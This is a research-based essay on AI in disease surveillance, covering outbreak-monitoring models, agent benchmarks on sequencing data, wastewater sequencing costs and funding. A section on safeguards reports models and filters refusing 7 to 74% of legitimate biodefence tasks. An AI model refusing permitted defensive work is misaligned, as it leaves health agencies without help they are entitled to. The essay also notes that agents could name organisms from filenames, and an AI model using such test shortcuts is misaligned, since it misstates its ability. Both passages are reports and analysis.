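A local news story can be the earliest sign of an outbreak. BEACON, a monitoring service at Boston University, uses a language model to translate and rank such signals. They come from HealthMap, an older system at Boston Children's Hospital that collects signs of disease from the web (*BU Launches an Open-Source Infectious Diseases Monitoring Tool*). 孫 (2025), an officer from Taiwan's disease control agency who visited the project, reports in *赴美國波士頓大學 BEACON監測計畫研習* that several hundred messages arrive each day and that an expert confirms each item before BEACON publishes it.

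BEACON's model, PandemIQ Llama, is a dedicated tool built from a general one. Yang, Talaei and colleagues (*PandemIQ Llama*) started with a small open-weight model from Meta, Llama 3.1, and trained it further on more than 500,000 documents, mostly medical papers, with the rest mainly from health agencies and Wikipedia. They tested it on 1,508 outbreak reports with 30 questions about each, such as which disease was responsible and how many people had it.

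| Model | Preparation | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Standard prompt | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o | Prompt written for the task | 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | Extra training on this kind of question | 77.4% |
| PandemIQ Llama | The same extra training, plus the document collection | 86.1% |

Training on the documents raised the small model's score by almost 9 points. But a better prompt alone raised GPT-4o's score by almost 15 points, and GPT-4o dates from 2024 and got no extra training. A current general model with a good prompt might well match PandemIQ Llama, though the paper doesn't test one.

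Replacing PandemIQ Llama with a general model would save little money. Boston University puts BEACON's funding at $6 million, from the National Science Foundation, the Gates Foundation, private donors and the university. Training the model on the documents took about 1,920 hours of graphics processor time, which would cost less than $4,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. Nearly all of the $6 million must be for other things, and BEACON would still need HealthMap's feed and the experts.

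General models have also done well without any extra training. *An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph* (2025) tested several on outbreak notices from the World Health Organization. On one kind of fact, GPT-4 reached an F1 score of 0.954. (F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of right answers that it finds, and a perfect score is 1.)

A general model's accuracy can vary a lot between diseases. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) used an open-weight general model, gpt-oss-120b, to list the outbreaks described in research papers. For Lassa fever, the model found all of them, and 83% of the entries on its list were correct. For Zika, it found 45%, and about half of its entries were wrong. A health agency would have to test a model on each disease before relying on it.

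### Identifying a known organism

A sequencing machine turns a sample into a file of short stretches of genetic code, often millions of them. Analysts clean the file, compare the stretches with a database of known organisms, and decide how strong a match has to be to count as a detection. Free programs do most of the computing, so a general model can help by running them, as it does with a debugger or a fuzzer.

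*BioSecBench-Surveillance* (Bhasin, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 100 disease surveillance problems. The agents had the data and context that a human analyst would have, but had to choose their own methods. They also had the standard programs, internet access and up to six hours. The team tried 16 pairings of model and harness, and ran each problem three times.

The two best pairings, which used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each correctly answered 50.2% of the problems they did not refuse. The table shows the average score across all 16 pairings for four of the seven kinds of problem.

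| Kind of problem | What the agent had to decide | Average correct |
|---|---|---|
| Source tracking | Which host or place the sample probably came from | 50% |
| Taxonomic classification | Which organisms are present, and in what amounts | 46% |
| Genetic engineering | Whether someone has engineered a sequence, and how | 35% |
| Anomaly detection | Whether anything unexpected is present | 20% |

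Two pairings with xAI's models scored 14 to 16% overall, which lowers these averages. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the figures are probably out of date. The paper gives no score for human analysts, so we can't tell how far behind them the agents were.

The agents nearly always picked suitable programs. Most of their mistakes came from the choices around the programs, such as which reference database to use or where to set a threshold. These choices compound. If an analysis needs k choices, and an agent gets each right with probability p independently of the others, the whole analysis is right with probability

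$p^k$

If an analysis involves five choices, an agent that makes each one correctly 87% of the time will get only half of its analyses right. At 98%, it will get 90% of them right. A modest improvement in judgement could therefore raise the scores quickly, which is a point in favour of the byproduct view.

The team also had to remove every clue to the organism's identity from the files, because agents could often name it from a filename without running any analysis. Similar clues may cause some easier tests of AI in biology to overstate what models can do.

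### Why the tools and databases still cost money

Nasri, Gurev and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery*, measured what a dedicated tool adds to a general model. They wrote 120 requests for virus records, such as all Lassa virus sequences collected in Africa between 2020 and 2025. AI systems tried to count the matching records in the public collection of NCBI, an American government centre, first on their own and then with gget virus, a free program the team wrote to run such searches the same way every time.

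| Model | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 67.1% | 98.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.2% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.3% | 99.7% |

The tool added 76 points to the oldest model but only 8 to the strongest, so another year of progress may make most of it unnecessary. For now it still helps even GPT-5.5, which got about 9% of its answers wrong without the tool and 0.3% with it. Mistakes at this stage are hard to spot because a data set with missing records looks normal, and everyone who uses it then works from incomplete data.

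Some mistakes come from the records themselves. One request was for influenza sequences from Korea. Three matching records had an empty location field and gave the region as just "Asia", with Korea appearing only in the name of the virus. Someone has to correct such entries or write software that allows for them.

A better model can replace the search program, but not the records it searches. NCBI holds more than 9 million records for the virus that causes Covid and more than 1.5 million for influenza A, because laboratories around the world submitted them and public institutions store them in a common format. These records matter most for a virus that appeared last month, since no existing model can have been trained on it.

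General models may also start to build specialist tools for themselves. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 worked largely alone for over a week to design and train a model that identifies cells with the same role in different animals. That model outperformed a recently published one 100 times its size. But Mythos 5 had to gather data on millions of cells from 138 species, which other people had to produce first.

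### Noticing something unfamiliar

The agents that Bhasin and colleagues tested did worst when nobody had told them what to look for. They often dismissed small amounts of a dangerous organism in a sample as harmless background. They usually detected that a sequence had been engineered but got the type or location of the change wrong.

This caution is understandable, because sewage contains a huge variety of organisms and users would soon stop trusting a system that raised an alarm about each one. But in early warning, a missed pathogen can do far more harm than an unnecessary second test. Agents also did somewhat worse on wastewater (37%) than on samples from patients (45%).

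Better reasoning will probably help, but the judgement also depends on knowing what is normal for a place. A trace of some bacterium may be routine in one city's sewers and alarming in another's, and only earlier samples from the same city can show which it is. This task is therefore the least likely of the six to be solved as a byproduct of general AI development.

A biological foundation model might help by flagging unusual DNA. A genome model, for example, learns how likely each stretch of DNA is given the surrounding sequence, so an analyst could look more closely at an organism whose sequence has an unusually low probability. This works only if the model was trained on the right kinds of organism.

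### Forecasting spread

Ordinary forecasting models work mainly with numbers, such as last week's cases. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built PandemicLLM, which uses language models and treats forecasting as reasoning about text. It can take in written public health policies and information about new variants as well as case counts. In *Advancing real time infectious disease forecasting using large language models*, they tested it on Covid across all 50 American states over 19 months, and it outperformed existing models.

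PandemicLLM started from general models, but its developers had to train it on data from Covid, which was exceptionally well recorded. In the first weeks of a new disease, there may be few cases to train on and no policies to use as input. Tests on past outbreaks have another weakness, because a language model's training text may describe how those outbreaks went. The best test would be a forecast published before the cases occur.

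### Immunity, vaccines and treatments

A virus escapes immunity when it mutates so much that antibodies from a vaccine or an earlier infection no longer work well against it. If analysts could predict this, vaccine makers could update their products sooner.

One recent result suggests that general models may become good at a related problem. Anthropic asked its models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus that companies adapt to deliver gene therapies. It used unpublished data from Dyno Therapeutics, so the models can't have memorised the answers. Anthropic had not explicitly trained its models for this task, but its Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models.

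But Anthropic describes shell assembly as the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting. Escape is harder to predict because it also depends on which infections and vaccines people have had. The result supports the byproduct view for one narrow skill but doesn't show whether that view holds for escape.

The evidence is stronger for designing treatments, where general models again work by running specialist programs. In another Anthropic test, Mythos 5 used protein-design tools without human help and matched or beat skilled people. The work produced strong drug candidates for nine of 14 targets. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the latest version scores 85.1% on designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, up from 79.1% for the previous version.

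Most targets in the earlier test related to conditions such as muscle disease and neurodegeneration, not infections. Drug companies will pay for such work, so design skill should keep improving without biodefence funding. A candidate still has to go through laboratory tests, trials and manufacturing before it becomes a medicine.

### Viral data that developers leave out

Evo 2 is one of the largest biological foundation models. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), the *Nature* paper that introduced it, describes training on 9 trillion base pairs, or letters, of DNA. The developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, animals and plants, to avoid helping anyone design a dangerous virus. A comparison by NVIDIA shows that the original Evo had the same gap. ScienceBlog reports that Evo 2 does no better than chance on some tasks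 involving these viruses.

This was a reasonable precaution, but it leaves the model weakest on the organisms that matter most to biodefence. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) compared two protein models, one trained with viral proteins and one without, on how well their predictions ranked the results of laboratory tests on such proteins. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0. The model without viral data scored 0.14 and the other about 0.26. Even the better score is low, so viral data alone wouldn't produce a reliable tool for defenders.

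Another option is to train on the viral data and restrict who can use the model. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, says NTI has developed ways to limit the most powerful biological models to responsible researchers and make their safeguards hard to remove. Ordinary sales seem unlikely to pay for such a model, because it would have few customers and its owner would have to vet each one. It is a stronger candidate for dedicated funding than most of the software in this section.

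### Safeguards that block defenders

General models can refuse legitimate defensive work, because AI companies filter requests about dangerous biology and defenders often have to make them. In the surveillance test, Anthropic's models refused 18 to 31% of the problems, depending on the pairing. OpenAI's models refused 27 to 29% in one harness and only 8 to 9% in another. Opus 4.8 tied for first place with scored answers for only 83 of the 100 problems. A refusal is as useless to a health agency as a wrong answer, so a system that accepts 70% of its tasks and gets half of those right solves only 35%.

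*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 61 tasks adapted from published research. One was to design small proteins that attach to a snake toxin, as an antivenom developer might. The models refused between 7% and 74% of the tasks, depending on the pairing. In most cases the company's filter blocked the request before the model reasoned about it.

*BioTIER* (2026) found less cause for concern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best model at refusing requests it should refuse, but it complied with only 76.3% of those it should have accepted, about 20 percentage points below many other models. Most of this shortfall came from requests near the boundary between the two, and little came from clearly harmless biology. That is reassuring for students and doctors, but less so for people who defend against dangerous viruses, since much of their work lies near the boundary.

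The strongest models have had the strictest limits. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update had cut these transfers by about 85%, mainly for health and educational questions. Virology questions still went to the weaker model. Nasri and colleagues also ran into limits, and reported that Sonnet 4, the weakest model in their table, was the newest public Claude model they could use for their work.

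People who analyse pathogens therefore don't automatically benefit from progress in general models. A company may judge that its new model is too capable in virology to be allowed to answer virologists' questions, and they then have to use an older one.

### Access for vetted researchers

AI companies have begun to let approved scientists past some of these limits. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers them Claude models, including Mythos 5.2, with safeguards that permit more biology work. Anthropic also offers credits of up to $50,000 per project, as described in *Expanding support for scientists*. As in open-source security, the credits don't pay the people who use the models.

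OpenAI's biodefence programme, described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, offers sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind, its model for life science research. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, an early participant, is testing the model in a system that screens orders for made-to-order DNA. OpenAI is also working with the US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and with the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which wants to speed up vaccine development during epidemics.

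Developers anywhere can apply for sponsorship, but OpenAI limits its separate government route to selected American and allied institutions. An outbreak may begin in a country whose health ministry has no approved account, and officials won't have time for vetting once people are falling ill. Funders could cover the cost of getting laboratories in such countries approved and trained in advance.

The makers of PandemIQ Llama avoided this problem by publishing the model for anyone to use (Kennedy, 2026, *Sharing open-source use of PandemIQ Llama LLM code*). BEACON has users in 154 countries. Open release is fairly safe for a tool that sorts news about outbreaks, but it would not be for a model skilled at analysing dangerous viruses.

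## The sampling and data that biodefence needs

Even a perfect model needs data from samples, as a measles outbreak in Oregon shows. The virus spread through a close-knit community that rarely sought medical care, and officials eventually counted 30 cases. Researchers later tested preserved sewage from the area and found the virus in samples from about ten weeks before anyone reported a case, according to The Independent's *CDC studies show value of nationwide wastewater disease surveillance*. Nobody had tested those samples at the time, so no software could have raised an alarm.

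A timely warning depends on every step from the choice of sites to a health authority's decision.

### Choosing where to look

Sewage is the most common source in the United States. It carries traces of pathogens from people who never see a doctor, and one sample can cover a whole city. *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, also describes its weaknesses. One treatment plant may serve hundreds of thousands of people, so a signal doesn't show which neighbourhood it came from. Nobody can link the signal to a patient's symptoms, and some pathogens may barely appear in faeces.

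Nasal swabs work better for respiratory viruses, and a clinic can link them to medical records, but someone has to persuade people to give them. SecureBio (2026), an American biosecurity non-profit, sends staff to collect swabs in Boston most days and had collected more than 16,000 by March.

Testing at airports can catch infections as they enter a country. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) pays for swabs from arriving travellers who volunteer, and for tests of aircraft wastewater. In a preliminary comparison by SecureBio, CDC and the company Ginkgo, human viruses made up a much larger share of the genetic material in aircraft wastewater than in city sewage. In November 2025, SecureBio also found mumps in sewage downstream of an international airport. The sequence exactly matched a vaccine strain used only outside the United States, so the source was probably someone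 who had been vaccinated shortly before flying in.

American wastewater testing sites cluster in cities and in states with enthusiastic health departments. In June 2026 California had 80 sites reporting to CDC, while Louisiana and Mississippi each had fewer than five (The Sick Times, *Wastewater testing is vital for public health*, 2026). Metropolitan counties make up 39% of American counties but about 60% of those in the national network (Mark-Carew, Bias and colleagues, *Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024*, 2026). This makes the network weaker at detecting diseases that people catch from farm animals. When bird flu spread among dairy cattle in 2024, the network raised the number of sites testing for that type of flu from 25 to 551, which shows that an existing network can change its targets quickly.

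### Collecting and sequencing

Workers at a treatment plant usually combine sewage from different times of day into one sample. Most American sites send about one or two samples a week to a laboratory, which extracts the genetic material and can then search it in several ways.

PCR copies a chosen stretch of genetic code until there is enough to measure. It is cheap, fast and sensitive, but it detects only the sequences its designers chose. In February 2026 two people in Wisconsin caught measles from unrelated sources. Wastewater tests detected one case before doctors reported it but missed the other, which was caused by an international strain behind about 5 to 10% of American measles cases in 2025. EIN Presswire's *CDC report notes challenges of using wastewater detection for measles, other viruses* (2026) also reports that officials later released a modified procedure that detects the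 strain better.

Hybrid capture uses short probes to pull a set of known pathogens out of a sample before sequencing. Metagenomic sequencing can find unexpected organisms, but it costs more and usually takes at least several days. It also reads human DNA, which raises privacy questions. Most American programmes use PCR to watch for familiar diseases such as measles and flu, and only a small share can detect something new.

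The largest public collection of untargeted sewage data comes from CASPER, a coalition of SecureBio, university laboratories and other partners. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 samples from 27 sites in nine states, covering 13 million people. The laboratories sequenced each sample to a depth of about a billion read pairs. A read pair is two short stretches of genetic code, read from the two ends of the same fragment.

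### Matching reads to known organisms

Comparing reads with a database of known genomes works badly for organisms that differ greatly from those in the database. *Contrastive Deep Learning for Variant Detection in Wastewater Genomic Sequencing* (2025) warns that this approach may systematically miss variants that have diverged far from the reference genome.

Analysts have two ways around this. The first is to look for suspicious features in the sequence itself. SecureBio searches for reads that join pieces of genetic code in a way that suggests engineering. Its *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* describes how this method detected an engineered cytomegalovirus, which turned out to be a harmless product of vaccine research near one of the sites.

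The second is to look for anything whose share of the sample is growing, as the Nucleic Acid Observatory Consortium proposed in *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (2021). An organism that is becoming more common stands out against a site's historical record even if it is new to science. But this method needs a long, consistent record, and ordinary changes in what flows through the sewer can easily disrupt it. *METAGENE-1* (2025) introduces a model trained on metagenomic sequences and takes a third route by flagging reads that the model rates as improbable. So far, its developers have only shown that the model can separate sewage data from mouse, human and random sequences.

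### How many people are infected by the time of the alert

The expected number of reads from a pathogen is

$E = N \times a$

where N is the total number of reads and a is the pathogen's share of the genetic material. That share rises with the number of people infected. For small outbreaks it is roughly

$a \approx B \times i$

where i is the fraction of the population that caught the infection that week. B is a conversion factor, which researchers have to measure for each virus and each way of processing sewage.

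Suppose a laboratory sequences N reads every week and raises an alert once it has seen K reads from the pathogen in total. Weekly reads add up over time in the same way as weekly infections, so the alert comes when the fraction of people infected so far, C, reaches

$C = \frac{K}{N B}$

Doubling the sequencing therefore halves the number of people infected by the time of the alert.

Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues at the Nucleic Acid Observatory, now SecureBio's detection team, measured B for several viruses in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*. They counted the reads from 11 human viruses in 481 untargeted sewage samples from four earlier studies, then compared the counts with estimates of how many local people had each virus. They also estimated the cost from published prices for preparing and sequencing the samples.

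One of those studies sampled sewage in California and found that when 1% of people caught Covid in a week, about one read in 4 million (2.4 × 10⁻⁷) came from the virus. If an alert required 100 viral reads, the laboratory would need about 430 million reads a week to detect a similar virus by the time 1% of people had caught it. Detecting it at 0.01% would take a hundred times as many.

| Reads per week | Infected by the alert | In a city of 1 million | Yearly cost for one site |
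|---|---|---|---|
| 430 million | 1% | 10,000 people | $144,000 |
| 43 billion | 0.01% | 100 people | $1.98 million |

If infections double every week, the deeper sequencing gives more than six weeks' extra warning. It would cost about $53 million a year at CASPER's 27 sites and about $2.6 billion at 1,300 sites, roughly as many as the national network has. But a system meant to spot a new pandemic probably doesn't need deep sequencing everywhere.

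These figures vary widely between studies. With data from another California study, the two costs were $271,000 and $7.87 million. With data from an Ohio study, they were $11.8 million and over $1 billion. Grimm and colleagues suggest that dilution by stormwater, time spent in the sewer and laboratory methods all contribute to this. A virus that spreads through faeces is much easier to find. For one type of norovirus, detection at 0.01% would cost between $141,000 and $5.91 million.

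Hybrid capture with a commercial panel for about 40 respiratory viruses cut the cost of detecting a Covid-like virus at 0.01% from $1.98 million to $69,100 in the first California study and from $7.87 million to $287,000 in the second. The saving applies only if the panel contains probes that match the new virus. Because the panel was developed for known viruses, it could miss the new pathogens that untargeted sequencing is meant to catch.

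### Choosing the threshold

The 100-read threshold is a choice, and Grimm and colleagues considered values from 10 to 1,000. For a well-known pathogen, one clear read may be enough. CASPER's first detection of wild measles came from a single case in an area with more than a million people. For an unfamiliar organism, analysts need enough reads to reconstruct part of its genome or to show that it is spreading.

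A lower threshold gives earlier warning but more false alarms. Nauta, McManus and colleagues (2023), in *Early detection of local SARS-CoV-2 outbreaks by wastewater surveillance*, simulated Danish sewage and found that the concentration of virus varies even when the number of infected people stays the same. If officials react to every rise, they will investigate many outbreaks that don't exist.

Thresholds can also be political. Truthout's *CDC Maps Are Downplaying the Current Surge in COVID-19 Infections* (2026), which is critical of the agency, reports that CDC raised its cut-off for "high" Covid activity in wastewater by more than 75% between 2024 and 2026. By the article's count, at least 37 states would have been in a higher category in late November under the 2024 rules. CDC has given technical reasons for the changes. Either way, better analysis of the same wastewater wouldn't have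 settled which category to use.

However good the analysis, it can't find a pathogen whose genetic material isn't in the data. If the expected number of reads is E, the chance that the data contain at least one is about

$1 - e^{-E}$

When three reads of a virus are expected, there is a 95% chance of getting at least one. If one person in a city of a million catches a virus that behaves like Covid in the first California study, a billion reads would contain an average of 0.024 reads of the virus, so about 98 times out of 100 a model would have nothing to find. Measles may behave differently in sewage, and SecureBio acknowledges that it can't judge how sensitive its network is without knowing how many cases the network missed.

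### From result to decision

If infections double every week, a seven-day delay doubles the number of people infected before anyone can act. Half of the results from CDC's national network now reach its database within seven days of sample collection, compared with 14 days in 2022. Laboratories typically test a sample within two or three days, and the results take about four more days to reach CDC. Most health departments upload their data by hand, and CDC encourages them to do so once a week. More frequent, automatic uploads would remove much of the delay without any advance in AI.

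CASPER's fastest result so far also took seven days, from a sample on 9 March 2026 to a warning about measles on 16 March. SecureBio thinks it could reach five days, or three with aggressive investment. If infections double weekly, going from seven days to three would mean about a third fewer infections by the time of the warning.

The result must also reach someone who can respond. Adalja and colleagues found that some programmes have no connection to the local health officials who would have to contain an outbreak, and that in some cases airport results don't routinely reach the nearest city. Warnings that do reach officials can be very useful. In August 2025, sewage in Mesa County, Colorado, tested positive for measles about a week before doctors confirmed two cases. Health officials traced 225 contacts of those patients and found five more cases. In New Mexico, a similar signal drew attention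 to a county about 300 miles from the outbreak that officials were then fighting.

This work takes staff. Homeland Security News Wire's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* reports that Congress kept CDC's budget roughly flat at $9.1 billion for 2026, but the agency's workforce had fallen by about 28% since late 2024. Officials may also hesitate to act on a signal they can't interpret. Researchers at Brown University point out that scientists still don't know exactly how wastewater readings relate to the number of infections, which limits the use of those readings in decisions.

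### Who runs the programmes and who pays

Public money pays for most monitoring. In the United States, much of that money came from emergency Covid funds that are running out. The American figures below are for fiscal years, which begin in October of the previous calendar year.

| Programme | Coverage | Payer | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC's genomic surveillance, including wastewater and travellers | About 1,500 sites and 45% of Americans at the 2020–2025 level | US government | $360 million a year in 2020–2025, $155 million in 2026, $70 million requested for 2027 |
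| CASPER | 27 sites, 13 million people | Mostly charitable funders, with some public and university money | Not stated |
| PRISM | England, including hospitals and transport hubs | UK Integrated Security Fund | £3 million over two years |

Reported totals for American funding differ because they cover different programmes. The Independent's article, from early 2026, describes a plan to cut the national wastewater system from about $125 million a year to $25 million. Adalja and colleagues also include airport monitoring and other genomic programmes. They want the full $360 million restored, and warn that a budget of $70 million would drastically reduce coverage.

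The wastewater network had about 1,300 sites in June 2026, down from 1,871 in 2024, although the two counts may not use the same definition. The Sick Times reports that the network has no dedicated line in the federal budget. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) and other organisations asked Congress for at least $120 million for 2027. A bill in the House would provide $150 million a year through 2030, but a House committee's draft budget encouraged the work without specifying an amount.

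Seven of the eight state health departments that answered The Sick Times had funding until at least mid-2027, mostly from earlier CDC grants. More than 100 sites were at greater risk because they depended on CDC's contract with the health company Verily, which was due to end in August. CDC said it would extend the contract to mid-September while it sought bids for a new one.

Private donors provide most of CASPER's money. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, pays for most of SecureBio's work and for sequencing at the University of Missouri. Inkfish, another private backer, supports laboratories in Missouri and Wisconsin. Funders who plan for the long term therefore have some influence over what the country can detect, but a charity can change its priorities as easily as a company can.

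In September 2026 the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) also announced PRISM, a new publicly funded programme that will look for known and unknown pathogens in the same sewage samples. It follows a £1.3 million trial that began in 2025, according to Pathology in Practice's *New wastewater monitoring techniques could catch pandemic threats early*. PRISM's budget of £1.5 million a year is still far smaller than the American programme's reduced budget. In continental Europe, falling sequencing costs have made wider monitoring more practical, but Psomopoulos et al. (2026) list a shortage of skilled staff among the obstacles to sequencing wastewater.

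The US Department of Homeland Security is preparing what it calls a major investment in biosurveillance. It is already testing about 16 detection technologies in the New York subway, and in September it launched a prize of up to $999,990 for algorithms that find threats in metagenomic data, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS S&T Augurs Major Biosurveillance Investments*. In July the non-profit Blueprint Biosecurity opened its first call for proposals on detecting unknown pathogens, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026).

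### Why so few customers pay

Companies in this field sell mostly to governments because early warning is a public good. Verily tests sewage because CDC pays it to, and most state programmes depend entirely on federal money.

Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* (2026) cites an estimate by RAND, an American research institute, that the US wastewater monitoring system could be worth nearly $1,500 per person in the first year of another pandemic on the scale of Covid. At $360 million a year, or about $1 per American, the system would be worthwhile on that estimate even if such pandemics came only once every few centuries. But few studies have rigorously tested whether wastewater monitoring is cost-effective, so the estimate deserves some caution.

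A private buyer would find it hard to capture that benefit. In most years there is no pandemic, so the buyer would get nothing for its money. A warning is useful mainly if governments act on it, and they will probably share it with everyone. Narrower products might sell. A hospital could pay to learn which infections are spreading in its wards, and a vaccine maker could pay for data on new variants, but neither has much reason to pay for a site that finds nothing unusual for ten years.

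### Data that nobody can scrape

AI companies can train models on anything on the public internet, which now includes some sewage data. Any company can train for free on the 1.2 trillion read pairs that CASPER has released, but only because donors paid for the sampling. Other data are much harder to get.

Clinical metadata is the information that goes with a sample, such as when the patient fell ill, how badly, and whether they had travelled. Without it, a genome doesn't show whether a new variant makes people sicker. Hospitals hold these records and must protect patients' privacy. Even Grimm and colleagues had to leave out some common viruses, because there was too little information about how many people had caught them.

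Baseline samples show what is normal at a site, and nobody can collect them later. If a gap in funding closes a site for two years, it loses the baseline record for those years as well as the warnings it would have given.

Governments often hold the timely sequences. Some American states share all their data with the federal government and others share much less, and the military and CDC run largely separate systems. Adalja and colleagues write that this "is not a technical problem" but one of governance, so officials have to agree on who may see what. Privately collected data can also be restricted. SecureBio says on its *Data* page that it shares as much as it can while respecting the restrictions its partners request.

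A general model could learn from any of these data if their owners released them. Somebody has to negotiate that release and, in the meantime, collect the baselines.

### How much of the bill AI can reduce

AI can already do some of the analysis. SecureBio's software flags a small fraction of reads for a person to check, but as the data grew, the flags threatened to overwhelm its reviewers. SecureBio now gives frontier models the flagged reads, a search tool and written criteria. The models settle the clear cases, which has cut the human workload by about 80%. This is good evidence for the byproduct view because SecureBio used existing models, although its staff had to build the system around them.

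*Comparing sampling strategies for early detection* lists the main costs of biosurveillance as getting approval, collecting samples, processing them, sequencing and analysis. According to SecureBio's *Predicting Virus Relative Abundance in Wastewater*, sequencing is likely to be the largest of these at scale. The savings from cheaper analysis therefore depend on its original share of the total cost.

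Suppose that one analyst, who costs $150,000 a year, can check the flags from ten sites that each sequence 430 million reads a week, and that the number of flags grows in proportion to the reads. The sequencing costs below come from the first California study, and the other figures follow from these assumptions.

| Yearly cost for one site | 430 million reads a week | 43 billion reads a week |
|---|---|---|
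| Laboratory work and sequencing | $144,000 | $1.98 million |
| Human review without AI | $15,000 | $1.5 million |
| Saving if models do 80% of the review | $12,000 (8%) | $1.2 million (34%) |

Cheaper review hardly changes the budget at the shallower depth, but it saves about a third at the greater depth, where the site might otherwise never find enough experts. The real percentages would be lower, because the table leaves out the cost of collecting samples, getting approvals and running the models.

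Better analysis could save more by reducing the number of reads needed to detect a virus. If a model could recognise a new virus from 10 reads instead of 100, the laboratory would need a tenth of the sequencing to catch it at the same stage. In the first California study, detection at 0.01% would then take 4.3 billion reads a week and probably cost well under $1 million a year instead of $1.98 million. However, general models have done worst at noticing unfamiliar organisms, and detection will always need at least one read.

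Choosing better sites and methods could help even more. The viral share for Covid varied several hundredfold across the studies that Grimm and colleagues compared. Raising the share tenfold saves as much sequencing as lowering the threshold tenfold. AI might help plan the experiments or predict which sewers give a strong signal, but it would need results from many sites to learn from. Adalja and colleagues want the government to review five years of data to see which sites and methods detected outbreaks. General models could do much of that review cheaply once the agencies pool their records.

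A model that could read hospital notes from across a region might detect a cluster of unexplained pneumonia before anyone sequenced a sample. It could also compare sewage readings with case numbers, which would give officials more confidence in the thresholds. The software may well be a byproduct of general AI development, but hospitals would still have to agree to share the records, under privacy rules that patients accept.

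For the American programme as a whole, the direct savings from AI look small. A little more than 3% of the $360 million, or about $11 million a year, went to CDC for managing the programmes, building dashboards and combining data. States also spend money on analysis, so AI could save more than that. But the budget fell by $205 million between 2025 and 2026, and no plausible saving on analysis would make up for that cut.

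## What earlier general-purpose technologies show about slow uptake

Cheaper analysis doesn't give a country more sampling sites, staff or agreements to share data. Similarly, electric motors did little for a factory until somebody paid to change the rest of the factory.

Economists call electricity, steam power and computing general-purpose technologies. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) describes such a technology as one that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving, and leads people to invent further things that use it. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) write that AI could meet all three conditions. The further inventions are called complements, as are the data, skills and new ways of working that a technology needs.

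### Why makers and users both hold back

A better motor is worth more in a factory designed for it, and redesigning a factory is more profitable when better motors are on the way. The motor maker and the factory owner each gain from the other's investment, but neither receives the full gain from its own, because the motor's price divides that gain between them.

Suppose a company could adapt a model to read sewage data for $30 million, and a group of cities could prepare their laboratories to use it for $60 million. If both do so, the gain is $100 million. If only one does, there is no gain. (These figures are invented.) Write V for the joint gain, c_m and c_u for the costs to the maker and the users, and s for the maker's share of the gain. The project is worth doing if

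$V > c_m + c_u$

but it goes ahead only if

$sV > c_m \quad \text{and} \quad (1-s)V > c_u$

With an equal split, the cities would spend $60 million to receive $50 million, so they don't invest. The company expects this and doesn't invest its $30 million either. A grant to the cities of slightly more than $10 million would be enough to start a project with a net gain of $10 million. A contract that gave the cities a larger share would also work, but it is hard to write when nobody can predict what the improved technology will do.

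Users also depend on one another. When one hospital adapts its systems to a new technology, it enlarges the market and gives the maker more reason to improve the product. Other hospitals then get a better product without having contributed to the improvement, so each has a reason to let the others go first.

The makers' side of this problem is already much smaller for AI. AI companies improve their models for programmers and office workers, so a city gets better analysis software whether or not it has prepared for it. The users' side remains, and it is worst where users receive only a small share of the benefit, as with early warning of outbreaks.

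### Electric motors in steam factories

Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. But a careful observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. These dates come from History News Network's retelling of an argument by the economic historian Paul David.

In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) tried to explain why measured productivity was growing slowly while new inventions were arriving quickly in microelectronics and communications. The economist Robert Solow had remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David argued that electricity had once looked just as disappointing.

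A steam-powered factory ran its whole production line from one large engine. Belts carried power to the machines, which all ran at the same speed. Builders therefore arranged the factory on several floors around the engine, and the engine's position determined how work moved through the building.

The first factories to use electricity mostly replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and left everything else unchanged. Buteau says in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a blog post about this research, that the change produced almost no measurable gain. Large gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own small motor. They could then remove the overhead shafts, put up lighter, single-story buildings, and arrange the machines in the order materials passed through them. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, redesigning the factory layout took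 a generation.

The delay probably made sense to factory owners. An owner with a sound four-storey factory would have had to abandon it to get the full benefit, and managers and workers first had to learn how to run the new kind of factory. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a later article in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, adds that this period of learning and investment can lower measured productivity at first.

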